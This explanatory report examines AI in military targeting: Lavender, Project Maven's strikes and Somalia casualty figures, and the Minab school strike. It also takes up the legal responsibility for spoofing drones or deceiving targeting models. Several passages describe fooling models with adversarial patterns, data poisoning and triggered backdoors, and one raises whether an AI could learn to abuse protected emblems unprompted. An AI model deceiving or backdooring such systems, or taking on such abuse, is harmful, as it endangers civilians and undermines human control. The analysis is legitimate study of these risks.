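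If the officers are right, Lavender is the clearest reported case of a model's wrong outputs leading to attacks on people. The errors did not require enemy deception, since a civilian who takes over a militant's old phone may inherit his pattern of calls, and a relative may share his contacts. A militant could also cause such an error deliberately by giving his phone to somebody else, but investigators do not seem to have shown publicly that this trick has caused a strike.

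### Project Maven's first strikes

The United States had been using machine-learning models in targeting since at least December 2017, when it introduced Project Maven's software to its operations in Iraq, Syria and Somalia. Google was the first major technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took a leading role. Little was known about particular strikes until the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson published the book *Project Maven* in 2026.

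One such attack took place near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019, during the US raid in which the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi died. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) draws on Manson's book and on interviews by the broadcaster NPR. Most US surveillance focused on Baghdadi's compound. About 300 metres away, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after NPR's investigation but never released the results.

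If the men were civilians, as Barakat says, the software could still have been right that there was a vehicle. The mistake would have come at the next step of the engagement chain, when someone treated a vehicle near the raid as hostile. Shabibi's account doesn't establish whether Maven also labelled it an enemy vehicle. Either way, the detection seems to have mattered, because observers could not have asked for a strike on a vehicle they had missed. A better detector can therefore increase the number of wrongful engagements if identification doesn't improve as well.

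Shabibi also looked for an effect across many strikes by comparing the two years before Maven reached Somalia with the two years after. He used records from Airwars, which has tracked alleged US strikes there since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. The last row of the table is derived from the first two.

| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
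|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for around 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from more deaths per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from about one in seven to one in five, is less certain. With so few strikes, a change that large could appear about one time in four even if the risk had stayed the same.

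Maven could have contributed to the larger number of strikes, since the Pentagon wanted it to find more targets and speed up attacks. But in March 2017 President Trump also declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the risk of each one. The new rules took effect about eight months before Maven arrived, so some of the strikes in the "before" column also took place under them.

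A fairer test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules. Outsiders can't do this because the number of strikes that Maven's algorithms assisted is still classified, according to Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), the version of the analysis on Airwars' site. The Intercept's version acknowledges that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible". It claims only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a narrower claim than its headline suggests. The figures don't show that Maven increased harm either. Wrongful engagements in Somalia were also not new, since a US strike in September 2016 had already killed up to 22 members of friendly forces.

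Manson's book gives some reason to doubt the early software. According to her figures, which Bot Mutiny relays, the first models detected objects in unfamiliar terrain with less than 30 per cent accuracy, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. His remark suggests that the military tolerated more risk there, but it doesn't identify any strike that went wrong because of the software.

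A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. As quoted in Bot Mutiny, the reply includes no figures. The critics and the company would need the same classified records to prove their claims.

### The school at Minab

By 2026 Palantir's Maven Smart System not only detected objects but also combined over 150 kinds of data, suggested targets and helped staff plan attacks. In the war with Iran it handled more targets than earlier staffs could have managed. The Trump administration claimed to have struck 11,000 targets in about the first month. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* quotes Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, as saying that planning for about 1,000 targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many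 targets in two weeks. At 12 hours a day, that would be about five minutes per target. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and his figure may not include other people's checks.

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles struck Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Early counts were higher, and Livingstone reported at least 168 dead. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, on land that had once been inside the base.

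Many people suspected that AI was involved. US forces had reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's language model, in the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary asking how much the military was relying on AI in Iran.

In March, former officials and people familiar with the campaign gave a different explanation in Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. They said the base was a deliberate target, meaning one that the military selects in advance, and had probably been on a list that analysts compiled over decades. By their account, the analysts had failed to notice changes in satellite images, missed public information about the school, or failed to enter that information in the database. Reviewers in the last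 day or two before the strike would have had little reason to doubt the entry unless they compared new images with old ones.

Later findings support the explanation that the data was outdated but give AI a larger part in the failure. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), published in September and based on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. Commercial satellite images showed that walls and new entrances had separated the school from the base by 2017. A 2018 image showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

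The age of the planners' images is less clear. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites an earlier New York Times finding that targeting officials relied on images about seven years old that did not show the school. But an image from early 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. Either the planners' images were older than that, or the walls and pitch were visible and nobody recognised them as signs of a school. In the second case, a newer image might not have helped. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that officials reviewed the building again in later years and still left the main database unchanged.

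Staff entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. They had little time, because the administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven took minutes to do work on target lists that had once taken staff hours. Some people at Central Command expected the software to warn them of old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials couldn't say why they expected this. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that nothing showed its software was to blame.

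At Minab, some staff seem to have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the data were sound. Psychologists call this an *omission error*, in which people miss a problem because an automated system didn't point it out. If Maven didn't check whether a base had become a school, the lack of a warning was not evidence that the site was still a base. The error at Minab differs from the automation bias in the drone and aircraft experiments, where a machine gave people advice that they could have rejected.

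A traditional planning staff might have chosen the same building without Maven, because the wrong entry was years old and several slower human reviews had failed to correct it. But the staff would have had more time per target, or attacked fewer targets on the first day. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine, though not compulsory, and officials don't know whether one would have found the school.

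The public evidence therefore points to a false record as the main cause, with misplaced trust in software contributing. Maven may have ranked the site highly, but nobody has shown that a learned model did the ranking or misread the data it received. Claude's part is even less certain. Albergotti reports that language models such as Claude scan and summarise documents for Maven but were not yet capable of making targeting decisions. Nobody has publicly reported that Claude summarised information about the school, let alone invented any.

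These findings depend heavily on officials who spoke anonymously and could not share everything they knew. The newspapers that repeated their account do not add independent confirmation. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that the Pentagon intended to withhold its report until after the elections at the earliest, though the investigation had been almost complete for months. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published the report since.

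### Could AI have caught the error?

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake. Software can compare years of satellite images and search far more documents than an analyst can. The school was also easy to find; Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. He compares the use of AI here with self-driving cars, which he says cause fewer fatal accidents than human drivers do, although a single crash can turn the public against them.

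The argument is persuasive about this error. The model would only have to point out that a wall had appeared or that a school had the same address, and people could then check. It wouldn't have to decide whether anyone was a combatant. A false alarm would usually delay a strike on a valid target, which is a much smaller mistake than killing children. This makes checking old data one of the safer uses of AI in targeting, at least when the target isn't about to move or shoot.

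The value of a checking tool depends on how many of its alarms people can investigate. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 planned targets have become civilian sites, and that the tool detects 80 per cent of those but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the valid targets. It would flag 4 civilian sites and about 100 valid targets. At ten minutes each, one person would need more than 17 hours to review them. The tool would also miss one civilian site, and a hurried commander might take the lack of an alarm as proof that the site was safe to attack, repeating the error at Minab.

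Palantir has since added a tool of this kind to Maven. According to a person familiar with the work, it re-examines the intelligence behind a target, looks for reasons to rule the target out, and has already caught some anomalies. Outsiders can't judge how good it is without knowing how many it missed. The tool also needs access to the right records. Software that searched only the main database would not have found the analyst's 2019 warning. Connecting that database to the system that held the warning might have helped as much as a new model.

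If an entry in a business directory is enough to remove a building from a target list, an enemy could also protect its headquarters by listing a fake school at that address. The fake listing would kill nobody directly, but if planners discovered several of them, they might begin to dismiss real schools as fakes.

The comparison with self-driving cars also has a weakness, because a car company can count crashes per mile, but no army has published its rate of wrongful engagements per strike with and without AI. If AI halved the error rate but tripled the number of strikes, wrongful engagements would rise by half. Albergotti acknowledges that automation allows more strikes and could, in the worst case, produce deadly errors on a large scale. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, told him there was a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

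### No known adversarial attack behind a wrongful engagement

There seems to be no public case of an adversarial attack on a learned model causing a wrongful engagement. In the cases above, the reported problems were old data, doubtful labels, hurried reviews or a drone that failed to get around a building. When DARPA explained the need for SABER, it likewise said that nobody had demonstrated such attacks in operational settings.

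An object altered to fool an AI model may have caused a wrongful strike without anyone confirming it. To confirm such a case, investigators would need the model, the image it received and the altered object. They could then remove the alteration from the image and see whether the model still gave the wrong label. Armies rarely disclose any of these things. An attacker who painted a civilian lorry to attract a strike would have good reason to keep it secret, and the force that fired might blame bad luck or poor visibility. The unencrypted computer from Zaporizhzhia is unusual because investigators may be able to test the software that guided the drone.

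Opponents also have simpler methods. Ukraine's wooden rocket launchers reportedly drew Russian missiles, but the accounts don't establish that a learned model identified the targets. At Minab, an ordinary database entry was enough to send a strike to the wrong building, and an enemy able to plant a similar entry could do the same without deceiving any model.

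## Who answers for an engagement caused by deception or model error

An attacker sends a satellite-guided armed drone towards a military headquarters, which is a lawful target. The defender launches no weapon but transmits false satellite signals, which cause the drone to calculate its position as two kilometres east of where it really is. The autopilot corrects to the west, and the drone explodes at a clinic two kilometres from the headquarters, killing several patients.

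The case is invented, though the incidents with stray drones in Latvia and Romania came close to it. The law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law) places duties on both sides, and lawyers disagree mainly about the defender's duties. Many of the rules come from the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

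### What the attacker had to do

The rule of *distinction* forbids directing an attack at civilians or civilian objects. In *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026), Maxime Nijs of Ghent University analyses a similar case, in which jamming diverts a drone into an apartment building. He concludes that the attacker did not breach distinction, because compliance depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, not on where the weapon landed. He notes that at least one scholar disagrees.

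The attacker must also respect *proportionality*, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precautions in attack* include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and cancelling the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

Known interference changes this calculation. If the attacker expects eight of ten drones to go astray, the expected military advantage is smaller and justifies less civilian harm. But Nijs thinks the attacker need not count people the diverted drones may kill, because he regards the diversion as the defender's own attack. He compares it to the defender shooting the drones down, in which case the attacker would not have to count people hit by the debris.

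The attacker may still have to make the drones harder to divert, for example by adding a second method of navigation. Nijs suggests that ignoring known jamming could make an attack indiscriminate. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 27*, an analysis of hacked missiles, says a duty to protect weapons against intrusion is plausible but acknowledges that states have not explicitly endorsed one.

### Whether the defender attacked anyone

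The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". If spoofing the drone was an attack, the defender had to weigh proportionality and take precautions in attack. If it was not, the defender had lighter duties, which were to take constant care to spare civilians and to take precautions against the effects of attacks as far as feasible. Such precautions include keeping headquarters out of populated areas and moving civilians away from headquarters.

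Nijs argues that interference is an attack if the defender can foresee that it will cause physical harm, even though a radio signal damages nothing by itself. The defender would then have to compare the likely deaths with the value of saving the headquarters, and use guns or lasers instead if they were available and endangered fewer people.

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, takes a narrower view in Articles of War's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026). He sees a strong argument that a defender becomes the attacker by taking complete control of a weapon and using it to harm the enemy. He finds it harder to call it an attack when the defender deflects the weapon without choosing a new target, because the violence is still that of the state that fired it.

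The Cyber Law Toolkit reaches a similar result for a different reason, which is that someone who diverts a missile into his own side's territory has not used violence "against the adversary". On this reading, even a commander who deliberately steers a missile into his own civilians to discredit the enemy has violated their right to life under human rights law but has not "attacked" them. Nijs would answer that the defender attacked the enemy's drone and that the deaths at the clinic were incidental harm from that attack.

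Whether deflection counts as an attack also matters for the attacker. Nijs excuses the attacker from counting the victims of diverted drones because the defender has to count them. That reason is much weaker if Boothby is right that deflection is not an attack. A court that accepted Nijs's rule for the attacker and Boothby's for the defender would leave the patients out of both sides' proportionality calculations.

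Spoofing may also give the defender more responsibility than jamming. A jammed drone lands unpredictably, but a defender who knows the drone's target and sets a false offset of two kilometres can work out roughly where it will land. If a map shows a clinic there, the harm is easy to foresee. If he chose the offset because of the clinic, he went beyond deflecting the drone and aimed it at the clinic.

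Different rules apply if the clinic is in a neutral country. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* assumes that Russian interference diverted the drones in the Baltic incidents. It concludes that Russia violated the Baltic states' sovereignty even if the diversion was accidental, because a violation of sovereignty doesn't depend on intent. It argues that an unlawful use of force "against" another state requires purpose, or at least conscious disregard of the danger. It also finds a breach of neutrality likely, because Russian operators should have known the danger from the March incidents before those in May.

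### Deceiving a model into firing

A force may be unable to detect that its targeting model has been deceived, even when it checks. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, imagines an enemy who makes an autonomous weapon classify handbags as rifles near a busy market, so that it fires at shoppers instead of his soldiers. Kwik proposes that the deceiver's responsibility should depend mainly on what he intended or could foresee.

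| What the deceiver wants the weapon to do | Is the deception an attack, according to Kwik? |
|---|---|
| Fire on its own side | Yes |
| Fire on civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Waste its fire on anything else | Yes, if he can reasonably foresee harm |
| Become less accurate in general | Yes, if he can reasonably foresee harm |
| Overlook his troops | Usually not |

A deceiver who counts as an attacker must take precautions, such as activating the deception only when few civilians are nearby. Timing affects what the deceiver can foresee. Someone who corrupts training data a month before a weapon is used may have no idea where it will operate, while someone who triggers a backdoor chooses the moment. Kwik therefore considers backdoors the most likely of these methods to qualify as attacks.

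Kwik's test is stricter than that of the Oslo Manual, a non-binding guide that legal experts published in 2020. The manual makes a hacker responsible for fire that he deliberately directs at a target. If he only foresees that the enemy's fire will become indiscriminate, the manual says he has probably breached the general duties of care, but it does not treat him as the attacker. Kwik wants to go further because even a careful force may be unable to detect an imperceptible pattern before its weapon fires, and then only the deceiver can protect the civilians.

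Corn, formerly the chief lawyer of US Cyber Command, is more cautious in *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, published on the blog Opinio Juris in July 2026. He considers a case in which generative AI produces false radar, heat or radio signatures that convince an enemy that troops are in a village where only civilians live. Responsibility may depend on who actually controlled the weapon, and Corn finds it hard to equate corrupting a decision with controlling it. He fears that equating the two could relieve the deceived force of its own duty to take precautions. He accepts, however, that foreseeable civilian harm may engage the deceiver's general duty of care.

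Kwik responds to this worry by arguing that the deceived force must keep testing and monitoring its weapons even when the deceiver counts as the attacker. But he limits that duty to deceptions the force could foresee and identify. The two sides could then disagree about whether a particular pattern was detectable, and the model needed to settle the question would probably be secret.

During the Second World War, Britain fed Germany false intelligence that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. If Kwik's test covered deceived people as well as machines, Britain would count as having attacked its own population, provided it could foresee the deaths. Under the Cyber Law Toolkit's reading it would not, because the victims were on Britain's own side.

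### Ruse and perfidy

Deception in war is generally lawful. A *ruse* misleads the enemy without abusing the protection the law gives certain people and objects. Camouflage, dummy launchers and false radio traffic are ruses, and spoofing a drone can be one too if it breaks no other rule. *Perfidy* means leading the enemy to believe that the law requires him to spare someone, while intending to betray that belief. The protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary this way. A bomber crew that transmitted an airliner's code to get within range and then killed enemy soldiers would be committing perfidy.

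The distinction is less clear when the deception targets a model. A printed pattern that stops the model from detecting soldiers works like camouflage. A pattern that makes it classify them as Red Cross staff works more like a false emblem, although a person looking at them would see their rifles. Kwik prefers to limit perfidy to the deception of people, since a machine only executes its programming. He finds the case for perfidy stronger if a human operator cancels a strike because of the false classification. On the opposing view, the weapon is an extension of its user's will, so deceiving the weapon deceives the user.

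A drawback of Kwik's preferred reading is that less of this deception would count as perfidy as machines take over more identification, even though real medics would still suffer if forces stopped trusting the label. Intent is also hard to establish, because an enemy who tests patterns until his soldiers survive may not know whether the model now classifies them as medics or civilians, or fails to detect them. Kwik and Wiese (2025) ask in *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* whether an AI system could learn such abuse without instruction.

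A related trick would be to make a model falsely detect dozens of civilians on the roof of a headquarters, so that the weapon cancels its attack. Kwik's first instinct is that this isn't human shielding, because it puts no real civilians in danger, but he thinks lawyers could reasonably argue either way.

### When a mistake is reasonable

When nobody has deceived the model, the main legal issue is whether the people using it did everything feasible to verify the target. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit, a breach requires more than a simple error of judgment. In its example, a state that could have identified its target precisely instead relies on flawed intelligence and aims a missile at a civilian neighbourhood. The commander's honest belief that the target was military would not necessarily excuse the state. The school at Minab raises the same issue, because the correct information existed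 in another American system.

A state can be responsible for such a failure even if nobody committed a war crime. The crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, and a soldier who genuinely mistakes a bus for a tank doesn't intend to attack civilians.

A known error rate makes that defence harder to accept. Suppose tests show that 90 per cent of the people a system marks as targets are combatants, and a commander approves attacks on 50 of them. He can say he believed each target was probably lawful. But he should expect about five mistakes, and if the errors are independent, the chance of making none is about 0.5 per cent. He can't call all of the mistaken deaths unforeseeable just because he didn't know which targets were wrong.

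The law sets no percentage at which such a system becomes unlawful. The protocol treats a person as a civilian in case of doubt but doesn't define how much doubt is enough. Kwik notes that the law requires the best effort to spare civilians, not a perfect system. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, points out that states haven't agreed on a tolerable error rate.

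A known error rate is therefore a stronger reason for extra checks than for a ban. If ten more minutes of checking per name would catch half the mistakes, a commander with no urgent reason to attack would find it hard to justify skipping the check. A force shouldn't be able to avoid this responsibility by choosing not to measure the error rate, since it can usually test a system before using it.

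### The dispute over the accountability gap

An *accountability gap* arises when an act would be a war crime if someone had intended it, but the weapon's autonomy means nobody did. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2023 that this gap is a reason to worry about autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the one that already exists for soldiers. For example, when a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions and kills civilians, the soldier who launched it isn't a criminal unless he suspected the fault. Heller also expects machines to misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do, partly because machines don't have human emotions or cognitive biases.

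Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, rejects the comparison between people and machines because most military AI works with people, and each can cause the other's errors. Programmers and data labellers shape what the model detects, which in turn shapes what an officer considers. After a wrongful strike, the targeting staff can blame the commander's demands, the commander can blame the intelligence, and both can blame the AI.

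She also doubts that anyone can show that machines err less, because armed forces lack statistics on human targeting errors. This lack of data weakens Heller's prediction, but it also makes it hard to prove that AI has widened the gap. Her stronger argument is that the existing gap is itself a problem, so it doesn't justify accepting more unpunished deaths.

Bo expects criminal law to place more weight on known risks and on failures to supervise. She warns against simply blaming the nearest operator, as investigators have sometimes blamed pilots for accidents after automation took over much of the flying. Programmers and the officials who review new weapons might also bear responsibility. She wrote in 2025 that no prosecution had yet tested these ideas on AI-enabled targeting. Punishing commanders for taking known risks might lead them to avoid a system with a published error rate and rely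 instead on an officer whose errors nobody has counted.

### What the Pentagon requires of its own weapons

The US directive on autonomous weapons is meant to prevent such errors before a weapon reaches the field. Its 2023 version requires realistic testing to show that a weapon works as expected against adaptive adversaries who use realistic countermeasures. Developers must test again after significant changes. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't necessarily mean approving every shot.

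The directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts some weapons, including semi-autonomous ones and supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need, but not the separate legal review. These rules largely don't cover software that only recommends targets, even though it may influence many more strikes than an autonomous weapon does.

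The directive is internal policy, so it gives victims no right to compensation. Its definition of an unintended engagement also may not cover cases where a commander was deceived. The update that the White House ordered in 2026 does not appear to be public as of early October, so the 2023 duties are the latest that outsiders can examine.

### Treaty talks and human approval

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement. Many states favour banning weapons that can't comply with the law and regulating the rest, for example by requiring human judgement and control. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

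The group held its last scheduled session before the convention's review conference from the end of August to early September 2026. Its experts can recommend a text but can't adopt a treaty, and the conference is not due until November. As of early October, the talks had therefore produced no binding rule.

Supporters of mandatory human involvement make legal and moral arguments. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to rule out autonomous weapons that target people, because recognising someone who is surrendering, wounded or no longer fighting requires judgement about behaviour and context. Campaigners add that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity. Scharre's argument that a person can stop after the first mistake also supports requiring human involvement.

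Requiring human approval can fail as a safeguard if the approver has no time to think. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September said human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. Their warning fits the reported 20-second reviews in Gaza and the experiments in which people accepted a machine's wrong advice. Bo makes the same point about systems that keep a person "in the loop" while software does most of the analysis.

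A useful rule would therefore have to require an officer's signature and also set the conditions under which he gives it. Limiting his workload would give him time to review each engagement, but he would also need evidence that didn't come from the model he is checking, and the authority to refuse without punishment.

### The military case against fixed limits

Some weapons have to react faster than a person can. A missile flying just above the waves may come into a ship's view less than a minute before it hits, and several may arrive together. If a person had to approve each shot, the crew could die. Attack drones that need permission to strike have a similar problem, because an enemy could stop them by jamming their radio link.

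Opponents of fixed limits also argue that the right amount of human control depends on the setting. A weapon confined for ten minutes to an area of open sea that contains only enemy warships may comply with the law without anyone approving each target, while the same weapon might not comply in a city. A treaty that required the same procedure in both places could prevent lawful attacks at sea and still allow careless ones in the city.

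These arguments are strongest for defence against missiles and weakest for planned strikes. Striking a building that has stood in the same place for years, or people on a list of names, doesn't require a decision within seconds. A rule could exempt weapons that shoot down incoming munitions and still require careful human review before an attack on a person or a building. The jamming argument is harder to answer, though a drone can be designed to abort when it loses its link if its owner accepts more failed missions.

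Verification is a further obstacle. Bo notes that software that proposes targets to a person could be modified to attack without one. An inspector might see an approval button but couldn't tell whether the next update would remove it. Armed forces may therefore fear that they would obey a limit while their enemies secretly ignored it. Limits on the number of weapons or the area they cover might be somewhat easier to check from outside, but checking them wouldn't show who chose the target.
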